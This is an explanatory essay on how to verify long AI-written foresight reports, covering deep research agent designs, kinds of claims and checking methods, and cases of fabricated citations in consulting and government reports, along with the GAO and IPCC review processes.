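# How to judge long AI-written foresight reports, and who checks their facts

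## What an AI-written foresight report contains and what there is to check

Strategic foresight is the organised study of possible futures to help people make better decisions now. Governments, businesses, universities and civil society groups all practise it. They usually produce a foresight report, which uses present evidence to describe possible futures and what to do about them. AI agents can now write such reports of a hundred pages or more, often for readers who know little about the subject, and someone has to check that the contents are right.

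Most foresight work falls into four types. Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of change, such as an odd court ruling or a small firm doing something new. Trend analysis groups those signs and follows them over time. A forecast states what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. Scenario planning differs from forecasting in a way that matters for any check. *AI in Journalism Futures* (Caswell and Fang, 2024) describes it as an attempt to understand the range of futures that present conditions allow, without predicting which will happen. Planners first list "driving forces", which are their assumptions about what is shaping events now. They then work out the "end states" those forces could lead to, and refine these into a small set of scenarios that hold up under criticism.

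### One project, done twice

Caswell and Fang's report is the human side of an unusually direct comparison. In early 2024 the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation, invited anyone to submit a 300-word scenario of how AI might change journalism over the next five to 15 years. It received 880 usable entries. Judges chose 40 applicants in a blind review, the organisers added 20 invited guests, and the participants expanded their scenarios into documents of three to five pages. In April all 60 attended a two-day workshop in Piedmont, Italy, guided by Robert Bood, a professional scenario planner.

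They produced five scenarios, including "Machines in the Middle", in which newsrooms run essentially without human journalists, and "AI on a Leash", in which regulation and other social constraints hold the technology back. The work took more than six months and involved nearly 1,000 people. The Open Society Foundations published the 56-page report that August. GPT-4 wrote the executive summary, which Caswell and Fang lightly edited, and they used AI for nothing else.

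In 2025 the project ran again with AI in place of the people, as Caswell explains in *A Human-written Preface* (2025). It used ChatGPT's Agent Mode, which OpenAI had launched that July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes, the agent could research public websites, uploaded files and connected sources such as email, and take actions such as filling in forms. With a good deal of help from GPT-5 Pro, a person wrote 12 prompts to match the steps of the 2024 project and submitted them in order. The agent did all the work between prompts, which Caswell estimates at "likely thousands of individual tasks". The raw material came from 1,000 invented personas and 20 "digital twins", AI-generated stand-ins for real people. The agent then wrote the whole report, including the headings, the acknowledgements and a critique of the project's own design.

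Caswell published the first result word for word, with no rehearsals. In the preface, Caswell warns that the 2025 report "contains some hallucinations and errors". A hallucination is content that an AI system made up, such as a study or a quotation that does not exist. Caswell does not say in the preface how many errors there are or where they are.

The invented participants make this report harder to check than the human version. Caswell and Fang report that the workshop agreed almost unanimously that AI would transform the information ecosystem, and a doubter could in principle ask the people who attended. Agreement among personas shows only what a model produced, and a digital twin's opinion is not evidence of what the real person thinks. The description of how the 2025 project ran is also the agent's own account, so a careful checker would want the logs.

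AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), is now marked as outdated. The case is therefore not a reliable measure of today's error rates, but it is still a good example of this kind of document.

### How an agent gets from a question to a report

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), these systems increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

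*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives the barest version of it. The agent has three tools: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. Given a question $q$, a search returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the full text of a page. The pages accumulate in an evidence pool $D = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$. When the agent stops, it generates a report

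$$r = f_\theta(q, D),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the language model with its trained parameters $\theta$. Three measures then give the quality of the report: factual grounding $G(r, D)$, consistency across sources $C(r, D)$, and completeness $U(r, q)$.

Each measure compares the report with either the evidence pool or the question, and none compares it with the real world. If a page in the pool is wrong, a report can be perfectly grounded in the pool and still make false claims.

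Larger systems divide the labour among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in which a lead agent draws up a plan, saves it to memory, and starts several subagents that search in parallel, each on its own part of the question. They send back findings, and the lead agent decides whether to look further. Once it has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where the citations belong. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design with an extra stage. Reader agents extract information from pages, an aggregator condenses the extracts into a "mini-report" for each task, and a writer agent writes the final text from the mini-reports.

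Both designs can introduce errors that are not visible in the finished text. If the writer works from a digest of extracts, a qualification on the original page, such as a small sample or a single country, can be lost at either of two steps before the sentence is written. If citations are added at the end, each one shows that some document matches the sentence, but not that the sentence came from it. The choice of pages also matters. Anthropic's human testers found that early versions of its agent consistently chose content farms (pages built to rank well in search engines) over academic PDFs and personal blogs. The engineers added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

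### What practitioners use AI for, and what worries them

Few foresight practitioners hand a whole project to AI, as Caswell did. In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, and the Forum published the results that November in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two thirds of the respondents already used AI in their work. Of these users, 69% applied it to trend analysis or clustering, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning. Most used it for early research, where it sped up the work by about 10 to 15%. Very few teams had built AI, including agents, into the entire process.

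The most common concern, which 30% raised, was the quality and trustworthiness of the output, which respondents found unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% raised transparency and verification, and 10% raised bias, since the systems rely on English-language, Western and historical data. These percentages count how often people mentioned a concern, so those who didn't mention verification may still have been concerned about it. Verification is the concern most relevant to long reports. Practitioners said that the sources and reasoning behind an output stay hidden, so checking it takes so much effort that the exercise turns into an audit. Only 27% of those using AI said that their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

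All of these people were foresight specialists, and most were probably describing a chatbot that helped with part of a job they otherwise did themselves. Someone who receives a finished report is in a worse position to check it.

### Five kinds of statement

Anyone auditing a foresight report has to sort its statements first, because different kinds need quite different checks. The examples below all come from an imaginary report on the future of local news.

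| Kind of statement | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Present fact | "Regional newspapers cut 1,200 reporting jobs in 2025." |
| Conclusion drawn from several sources | "Small newsrooms are adopting AI faster than large ones" (with four surveys cited). |
| Forecast | "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 most adults under 25 will get their news mainly from AI assistants." |
| Scenario detail | "It is 2034, and the last reporter in town sells her notes on council meetings to rival AI agents." |
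| Recommendation | "Foundations should pay for public archives of local records before 2028." |

A claim is a single statement that someone could check and find right or wrong, and the clearest example is a statement of present fact. The checker finds the source, reads the passage, compares the number, name or date with the one in the report, and then considers whether whoever wrote the source was in a position to know.

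A conclusion drawn from several sources takes longer to check, because the checker has to read all four surveys and see whether they count the same thing. "Adopting" may mean owning a licence in one and daily use in another. There may also be a fifth survey with a different result. The conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate. One fault to look for is smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited sources, taken together, allow. Caswell and Fang's summary would be easy to smooth. The workshop participants agreed that AI would transform the information ecosystem, but they had difficulty saying how and often fell back on extensions of the status quo. A digest that reported only the agreement would mislead, even though every sentence in it was true. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* identifies reconciling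 sources as the main challenge for deep research agents, ahead of looking up scattered facts, so errors are likely in conclusions of this kind.

Although nobody can know yet whether a forecast about 2030 will come true, a checker can ask whether it is worded precisely enough to score when the date arrives, whether the current facts it relies on are right, and whether its probability fits how often similar things have happened.

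A checker can examine whether a scenario detail follows from the driving forces and whether those forces are real, which is again a matter of present fact. The detail itself can't be checked as true or false, because the reporter in the example does not exist and a 2034 without her would not refute the scenario. The larger danger is that someone mistakes the scenario for a description of the present. Caswell and Fang's summary uses the present tense to describe "Machines in the Middle", a future in which AI "enables newsrooms to operate essentially without human journalists". It is clear enough on the summary's own page that this is a scenario, but if someone copies the clause into another document without its label, it becomes a false statement about the present.

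A recommendation rests partly on values, which no source can settle, but a checker can examine the step from evidence to advice. This means identifying the claims that must be true for the archives to be a good use of money, and asking whether the advice would change if one were false. A key claim is one that, if false, would change a conclusion of the report. A checker with limited time needs to know whether the figure of 1,200 lost jobs is incidental or the whole reason for the recommendation.

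A single sentence often combines several kinds of claim. For example, "Because regional papers have lost half their reporters, most towns will have no local news by 2035" contains a present fact, a causal conclusion and a forecast. A checker has to separate these before doing anything else.

### Existence, support and truth

When people ask whether a statement about the present "has a source", they can mean whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, or whether the claim is true. Opening the link or looking up the title is usually enough to check that a source exists, and this catches fabricated references, some of which have reached published reports. Checking citation support, which is whether the source says what the report says it does, requires somebody to read the passage. Checking whether the claim is true may require evidence from outside the source.

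Whether a cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. The summary of the practitioner survey on the page for the OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* includes the finding that "most foresight professionals are already using AI". If an AI-written report repeated this and cited the page, the source would exist and support the sentence almost word for word. The sentence might still be false, because the 167 respondents came from three networks, those of the OECD, the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation, and people with an interest in AI may have been readier to answer. A report could also correctly state that Caswell and Fang's workshop took place in Piedmont but cite the same OECD page, which doesn't support the claim.

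The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion between whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Anthropic graded its research agent with a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a report. The engineers explain one criterion, "factual accuracy", as whether the claims match the sources, and another, "citation accuracy", as whether the cited sources match the claims. Both test only whether the sources support the claims. A separate criterion for source quality favors primary sources over weaker secondary ones, which is closer to a test of truth but still doesn't establish that the claims are true.

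*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a report can score well on overall quality even when individual citations can't be verified. According to the survey, a test called DeepResearch Bench scores the quality of a report separately from the accuracy of its citations.

### The reader who does not know the subject

The essay *Deep Future* introduces an AI agent for scenario planning and opens with an example of someone using it. The user, presumably not a mining analyst, reads a news story about rare-earth minerals, gets curious and starts the agent. The agent produces an analysis of supply chains, chips and defence technology, with scenarios and early warning signals. Its developer describes this as a multi-day strategic analysis done in 15 minutes.

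A mining analyst will probably notice an output figure with a dropped zero, because it is a tenth of what they expect. A newcomer has no expected figure to compare it with, and the sentence is as confident, and carries the same citation, as it would with the right number. Newcomers can notice that page 12 contradicts page 80, or that a link is dead, but they don't know the subject well enough to notice that a claim sounds wrong. Because they are learning the subject from the report, an error they accept early becomes part of what they judge later pages by.

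The facts could be checked by four main parties. The publisher could do it, since it puts its name on the report and can be held responsible for the facts. Specialists in the subject could do it, as could a verifier, which is software that looks for evidence on each claim and gives a verdict. The reader, even a newcomer, could do it if the sourcing is good enough to lead from each claim to the passage behind it. The World Economic Forum gives most of the checking to expert practitioners, and also suggests running different AI tools in parallel to check results. Caswell printed the 2025 report unchanged under a one-line warning, which left the checking to the reader.

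## The case for making the publisher answer for the facts

The simplest way to get a report checked is to make whoever signs, sells or publishes it responsible for checking it, and to penalize them for errors. A publisher can check a report with less work than anyone else because it has the drafts and, if an AI agent did the research, the logs. One check before publication also saves every reader from doing their own. Publishers can usually afford the work, since looking up a footnote takes a few minutes. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a 237-page report, or more than A$1,800 a page.

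Being able to check is no reason to do it, though. A firm that thinks only about money will pay for a check if

$$c < p \, d \, L,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $p$ is the chance that it catches a serious error, $d$ is the chance that an outsider would otherwise have noticed that error after publication, and $L$ is what the firm would then lose. If the readers are new to the subject, $d$ is low, because they seldom notice anything wrong. The firm can then save money by not checking, even when its errors do readers a lot of harm. People who want publishers to answer for the facts are mostly trying to raise $L$.

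### Deloitte's refund in Australia

The Australian report is the best documented case, because the client released its correspondence under freedom of information law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had asked Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for people on income support, and the department published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited an unfamiliar book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, which turned out not to exist. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story, Rudge found up to 20 errors. Rudge thought an invented quotation from a federal court judge was more serious than the fake academic references, because the report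 was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the problem from a journalist on 22 August. Deloitte's staff apologised and told the department that they had transcribed some citations badly. On 2 September Deloitte told a different department, Finance, that staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but it complained that nobody had told it AI was behind the false references.

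Deloitte returned about 22% of its A$440,000 fee, though news outlets disagree about the amount. In its letter of 8 September, the department demanded the final instalment of the contract, A$97,587.11 including tax. The Finance Department later told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), and the employment department confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was just over A$97,000, or US$63,000. iAfrica instead reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, but it seems to have confused currencies, because the whole A$440,000 contract was worth US$290,000.

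The refund alone probably gave Deloitte little reason to check the report. Suppose a check had an even chance of catching these errors, and an outsider had a one in five chance of noticing them. If the refund were the only loss, the check would have been worth less than A$10,000 to Deloitte, or about 2% of the fee. The embarrassment presumably did the firm far more harm than the refund. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for its staff's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". So the firm had a way to check the report and its staff skipped it, as one would expect from the argument about incentives.

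### Other reports with false references

Several other publishers have had the same problem. The details of a Canadian health plan in the table below come mainly from Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The count for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, comes from heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, and the South African count comes from iAfrica. GPTZero investigated EY, KPMG and PwC, which with Deloitte make up the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, in its article series *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero sells software for finding fake citations, so it has an interest in finding many of them. The *Financial Times* verified its findings on KPMG and PwC.

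| Document | Length and price, where known | Errors | Who found them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | 526 pages, nearly C$1.6 million | Several invented papers; no total | *The Independent*, a provincial news outlet | Deloitte corrected citations and stood by its advice |
| EY Canada's report on fraud in loyalty schemes, late 2025 | 44 pages, marketing material | 16 of 27 sources invented, misattributed or behind broken links | GPTZero | EY took the report down |
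| KPMG's report on AI agents and customer experience, October 2025 | More than 40 pages | 5 of 45 citations accurate, 28 altered or partly fake, 12 too vague to identify | GPTZero | KPMG took the report down |
| Four PwC Middle East reports, 2024 to 2026 | Marketing material | 4 fake citations, and many real sources that do not support the text | GPTZero | PwC said it was updating citations |
| An ENISA threat report, late 2025 | Public document | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong | Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university | ENISA admitted the errors and corrected some links |
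| South Africa's draft national AI policy, April 2026 | Public document | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | News24, a news site | The government withdrew the draft |

Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* gives the table's broader definition of the 16 bad EY sources. Some accounts describe all 16 as nonexistent, but a broken link may once have led to a real page.

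Outsiders found the errors in every one of these documents after publication. It took about seven weeks for the Australian report, six months for the Canadian health plan and around eight months for KPMG's. Meanwhile, other people were using the reports. GPTZero found a reference to the EY report in a *Canberra Times* article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried. The publishers had missed errors that a stranger with a web browser could find. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined ENISA's reports, said that "all it would have taken was one click". Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish news article, also found that outsiders had caught the errors in every case it compared, but it adds that nobody can count the errors that firms quietly fix before publication. So these cases can't show that publishers are generally bad at checking.

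The publishers have tended to reply that the false references don't affect the conclusions, as Deloitte did in both Australia and Canada. In the Canadian case this is hard to accept, because *The Independent* found that the health plan drew on invented papers for its conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If a report's conclusions would be the same without its sources, the sources were only there for show. Rudge called the academic references in the Australian report "tokens of legitimacy". A firm that has just published false references is a poor judge of whether they matter, so a client would do better to ask somebody else.

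### Refunds, disclosure and withdrawal

Only paying clients can demand a refund, so nobody could demand one from EY, which published its report to advertise its cybersecurity services. Clients who do pay have begun to ask for their money back more readily. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays an investigation by the *Guardian*, the state government paid $166,000 for a study of possible university mergers and wants compensation. The study contained fake references and arithmetic errors. In one scenario, it gave the sum of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million instead of $659 million. In another, the total was $311 million too high.

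In that study, Deloitte had said that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but this disclosure did not lead anyone to add up the columns. Disclosure can help clients who act on it by showing them where to look, which raises $d$ in the inequality above. iAfrica reports that Canada's government now requires bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" and reserves the right to assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Such a clause has to be precise, as the Australian case shows. When Deloitte listed its corrections for the department, it said that it had added a note on the approved use of AI in the technical work, but it did not mention a note on the use of AI for citations, which had caused the trouble.

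Contract clauses about AI can also lead to arguments over whether AI caused an error. GPTZero rejected 15 of the 89 sources in a report on African agriculture by the consulting firm Accenture and researchers at IE University in Madrid. TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* reports that Accenture blamed people for the errors and denied that AI had invented anything, but agreed to correct and reissue the report. A false source misleads readers whether a person or an AI made it up. If the contract simply requires accurate facts, nobody has to establish which one did.

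Governments and agencies have dealt with faulty documents in very different ways. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft policy and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). When reporters found nonexistent studies cited in a White House report on children's health in May 2025, the press secretary spoke of "formatting issues" and the administration posted a revised version within hours. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the agency's 87-page report from October 2025, now ends with a log of changes. Its two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, both read "References edited", so someone who relied on the October version can't learn from the log which footnotes were wrong.

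Individuals have received the harshest penalties. South Africa suspended two officials over the AI policy, as Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports. The country's Department of Home Affairs suspended two more after invented references turned up in its white paper on immigration. It also hired a law firm to review every policy document produced since OpenAI released ChatGPT, iAfrica reports.

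American courts go further, because lawyers there have a professional duty to verify the cases they cite. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without personally checking the citations. After more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against the client in February 2026, and in October ordered $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

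### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law gives publishers a reason to take responsibility for AI-written text. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that it was artificially generated or altered. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the article to apply from 2 August 2026, after the EY, KPMG and ENISA reports were published.

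A think tank in Brussels that publishes an AI-written report on the future of energy could therefore leave off the label if an editor had reviewed the report and the think tank accepted editorial responsibility for it. Readers would have somebody to complain to, but much less assurance that the facts are right, because the article does not require the reviewer to open any of the sources. An editor could read for tone and structure, approve the text and still meet the wording of the exemption.

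Named authors are no guarantee either. EY's report credited two partners and a senior manager. When a report has no label, someone may have checked every claim or only skimmed the text, and the reader can't tell which. A short statement of what the reviewer did would be more useful for judging accuracy than the label, but Article 50(4) doesn't require one.

### Can a responsible publisher actually check?

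The most obvious objection is that being responsible for facts doesn't make anyone able to check them. Scientific publishing is a fair test, since authors put their names to papers and journals can retract them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Columbia University researchers found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a medical database, in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. In a second study, of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, the same team found a rise from one in 1,600 to one in 435.

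These figures show that the responsibility authors and journals already bear has not stopped the problem. It may still have some effect, because AI use has grown as well and nobody knows what the rate would be if authors had nothing to lose. Penalties also vary. A Korean researcher received a three-year ban on journal publications over a government-funded study of China's space industry that had errors in 17 of roughly 40 references. But a journal has to notice the errors before it can punish anyone.

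Deloitte's attempt to correct the Australian report is more troubling for the proposal. Its chief risk officer directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review, and it delivered a corrected report on 26 September 2025. According to the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another version replaced this one on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections". The page doesn't list the corrections, and they may be minor. Even so, a large firm that was under public scrutiny and had every reason to be careful apparently did not get everything right on the second attempt.

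A supporter of publisher responsibility can answer that a publisher that can't check facts itself can hire specialists or pay for software. Most of the errors in the table could have been caught without either. South Africa's internal checks missed invented journals that a search would have exposed, and the New York lawyer could have looked up 60 cases in an afternoon. Errors like these were due more to the publisher's unwillingness to check than to its inability. The objection is stronger for conclusions drawn from several sources, because a publisher may not employ anyone who knows what the sources leave out.

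### Fake footnotes are the easy part

A fake footnote is also about the easiest error to catch. If publishers suffer only when someone exposes a fake source, they will make sure that their sources exist and may do little else. In the KPMG report, for example, GPTZero checked both whether each citation was accurate and whether the source supported the text. Of the five citations it accepted as accurate, only one fully supported the claim attached to it, two supported it partly, and two did not support it at all. GPTZero classed six other citations as hallucinated because of wrong titles, authors or dates, yet the sources they seemed to point to did support the claims. A publisher who only corrected the reference list would have fixed those six but left the worse errors, the claims that their sources didn't support.

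The PwC reports are closer to foresight, since one of them predicts the market for electric and self-driving vehicles in the Gulf. Across all four reports, only four citations met GPTZero's strict definition of a fake. But the vehicle report put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the larger number came from data on electric car sales. The agency's report is real, so a check for fake sources would not catch the error. A planner who used the number to estimate how many chargers the Gulf will need would start from a figure more than three times too high. Accenture's report made a similar error, ranking Ghana 47th in an index of governments' readiness for AI when the index placed it 141st.

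An easy check of the footnotes may still show which reports need closer checking, since GPTZero found that reports with fake citations also tended to contain fabricated claims. I would be wary of relying on this correlation, though, because GPTZero went looking for reports with suspicious citations.

A better reply is to make publishers answer for their claims as well as their citations. The people a report describes can often tell at once whether it is right. KPMG wrote that the Swiss bank UBS had built AI agents into its investment advice, risk management and compliance work, and that Swiss Federal Railways had agents to plan and book trips. Both organisations told the *Financial Times* that this was wrong, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. KPMG could have asked them before publication. These cases can't show how common unsupported claims are in AI-written reports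 generally, because investigators picked them for their errors.

### The reader who has no publisher

Someone who asks an AI agent for a private report has no publisher to hold responsible. No firm signs the report, and Article 50(4) doesn't apply because nobody publishes the text. The company that sells the agent is the nearest substitute, but a refund on a single report would be tiny, and the company never sees most of the decisions people base on its output.

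Private users also have different incentives, because they suffer the consequences themselves when they rely on a false claim. They already have a strong reason to check, but they lack the knowledge to do so, and penalizing someone else won't give it to them.

Private users would still benefit if publishers were more careful, because agents read what publishers put online. GPTZero found that a blog post on a financial technology site cited a McKinsey report that does not exist, and that the same citation appeared word for word in EY's report six months later. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the EY report. Someone who had never heard of EY's report could therefore receive a private report that repeats its errors and cites a Big Four firm as the source.

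## The case for checking by specialists

People who want specialists to check AI-written reports value the kind of knowledge that let Chris Rudge spot the invented book in Deloitte's Australian report. Someone new to batteries could check every footnote in a battery report, confirm every number, and still not know that nobody in the field takes the main source seriously. They might also miss that a later study overturned a finding, or that the report compares the price of a single cell with that of a whole battery pack. Reading the cited pages more carefully won't help, because the evidence against the report's claims is on pages it doesn't cite.

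Some institutions that publish long reports have built their checks around outside readers and specialists, and have written down how those checks work.

### Every sentence at the GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. The team behind a GAO report must link every sentence to the evidence for it, which GAO calls "indexing" (GAO, 2019). An analyst who did not work on the report then "references" it. The analyst opens each link, decides whether the evidence is sufficient and credible, and approves or rejects the sentence.

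According to GAO (2025), in-house economists, actuaries, nurses, biologists and other specialists advise the team throughout and review the final draft before the line-by-line check. They look at the draft's accuracy, its treatment of context, and whether the methods support the conclusions.

The GAO's referencer has to come from outside the team but doesn't have to know the subject. The GAO uses specialists only for questions of method and context, which counts slightly against the view that they should check everything. The GAO also reviews the quality of its checking every year, and foreign auditors examine it every three years. They gave it the highest possible rating in 2023, but that rating measures whether the GAO follows auditing standards, not how many errors get through.

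### Review at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies on specialists much more heavily. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) describes the process. Scientists write a first draft from the published literature, and any expert can register to comment on it. The authors revise the draft, and experts and governments comment on the second version. After another revision, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and accept the underlying report. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. The Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, drew 206,478 comments.

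Authors could easily brush off comments they don't like, so under the IPCC's rules (2013) each chapter has review editors, normally two to four, who may not write or review the material they oversee. They make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, and they report on this in writing. The authors remain responsible for the final text.

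*Peer Review* (2022), a book chapter by an IPCC lead author, points out a general weakness of reviews by scientists. Unlike financial auditors, reviewers rarely try to test any part of a study. They rely on what they know and assume the authors are honest. That is reasonable when the author is a colleague who has read the papers they cite, but much less so when the author is an AI agent that may have made up a paper it cites.

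### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 a very confident but mistaken forecast got through the IPCC's process. The second volume of the Fourth Assessment Report, which covers the effects of climate change, said that if current trends continued, the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. The next sentence said their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, but their real area is about 33,000 square kilometres.

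Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced the numbers to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* applied the figures to the Himalaya and turned 2350 into 2035. It also attributed the prediction that the glaciers would disappear to a report by another glaciologist, Syed Iqbal Hasnain, which contains no such prediction.

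The IPCC almost certainly copied from the magazine, because the wording and a table of glaciers are nearly identical. Both tables list one glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year instead of 23, because someone divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. But the IPCC cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which gets that division right and doesn't contain the 500,000 figure. Climate scientists at RealClimate (2010) found that the WWF citation appears in neither of the drafts sent out for review, so reviewers could not have checked the cited source.

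The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and none criticised it. Several people objected to the second draft. The comments and replies below come from the IPCC's (2006) record of the second-draft review.

| Reviewer | Objection | Authors' reply | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The glaciers vanish in one sentence and cover 100,000 km² in the next | "Missed to clarify this one" | The contradiction stayed |
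| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Retreat rates from elsewhere are needed to show that Himalayan glaciers are retreating faster | "Revised the section" | No such rates |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Large glaciers in the western Himalaya may be growing; several papers suggested | "Was unable to get hold of the suggested references" | None of the papers added |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | The section has only one reference | "More references added" | Two more, one of them the WWF report |

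Of these objections, only Fowler's clearly needed a specialist. Saltz, an ecologist, compared two neighbouring sentences, and Hanson counted references. But nobody in the formal review seems to have noticed that the starting area was 15 times too large, though a glaciologist probably would have. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author of the IPCC's volume on physical science, says he alerted the IPCC to the paragraph in 2006, before it was published.

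The reviewers had given the authors enough warning, but the paragraph remained because nobody made the authors act on it. Yale Climate Connections counted eight comments on the section that the authors answered by saying they had revised it. In five of those cases, the text did not change.

On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glacier loss would speed up and reduce water supplies. A year after the scandal, Carbon Brief judged this the only substantial mistake anyone had found in the 938-page volume, despite rigorous searching. The InterAcademy Council does mention other errors, so people may disagree about what counts as substantial. The volume's record is still good for a document of that length, and supporters of specialist review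 can fairly cite it.

### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The Council's committee blamed the authors for not considering good comments carefully, and the review editors for not making sure they did. It recommended that review editors use their full authority and write a summary of the most significant issues soon after the comments come in. Authors would then answer those issues in detail and other substantive comments briefly, and would not need to answer purely editorial ones.

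The committee also asked for stricter rules on sources from outside peer-reviewed journals, and for each of these sources to be flagged in the report. It wanted extra reviewers for key conclusions and for topics that come up in several chapters. It was concerned about independence too, because the people in charge of preparing an IPCC report also choose its review editors. The US National Research Council avoids this by giving the job to a separate committee of about 30 members, which reports directly to the governing board.

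Overload is still a problem. The IPCC still promises in its fact sheet to respond in writing to each comment. According to *Peer Review*, one chapter of the latest report had three review editors, one exceptionally diligent and two less so. Alongside their day jobs, they had to evaluate a highly technical chapter of 100,000 words and thousands of comments.

### A 300-page report in eight fields

A 300-page AI report on how the Gulf states will feed themselves in 2045 might cover agronomy, water engineering, climate, energy, trade, finance, labour and law, with an average of 37 or 38 pages on each. Copying either institution in full would be impractical. At 15 sentences a page, the GAO's rule would require 4,500 verdicts, and the IPCC's would require 16 to 32 review editors for eight chapters. One review editor for the whole report would be more realistic, provided it isn't the person who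 ran the AI agent.

The IPCC lets reviewers choose what to read. For its report on cities, they can read the whole draft or only the chapters they prefer (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). This works well enough with hundreds of volunteers, although the glacier error survived in a chapter that received 1,553 comments over two rounds. With only a handful of reviewers, some pages would go unread, so the review editor has to assign every page to someone. Two specialists per field would be better than one, since a single reader can easily miss something, and that already means 16 people.

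Each claim should go to a specialist in the field whose evidence would settle it, whichever chapter it appears in. If the agronomy chapter gives a price for solar power, the energy specialist should check it. The glacier paragraph was in a chapter about Asia, while the glaciologists were working on a different volume. Under IPCC rules, each working group is supposed to have the others cross-check shared material, but sending each claim to the relevant field is simpler.

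Some claims need several specialists at once. Suppose the report concludes that cheap solar power will make it affordable to grow wheat with desalinated water. The energy cost of a tonne of wheat is

$$C = p \times e \times w,$$

where $p$ is the price of a kilowatt-hour, $e$ is the number of kilowatt-hours needed to desalinate a cubic metre of water, and $w$ is the number of cubic metres needed per tonne. With invented values of $0.03, 4 and 1,500, the cost is $180. The energy specialist approves the first number and the water engineer approves the second. The agronomist recognises the third as a fair world average and approves it too, because nobody mentioned that the wheat would grow in the Gulf. If it needs 2,500 cubic metres there, the cost is $300. Each specialist has to see the whole calculation, and the review editor has to ask whether the numbers belong together.

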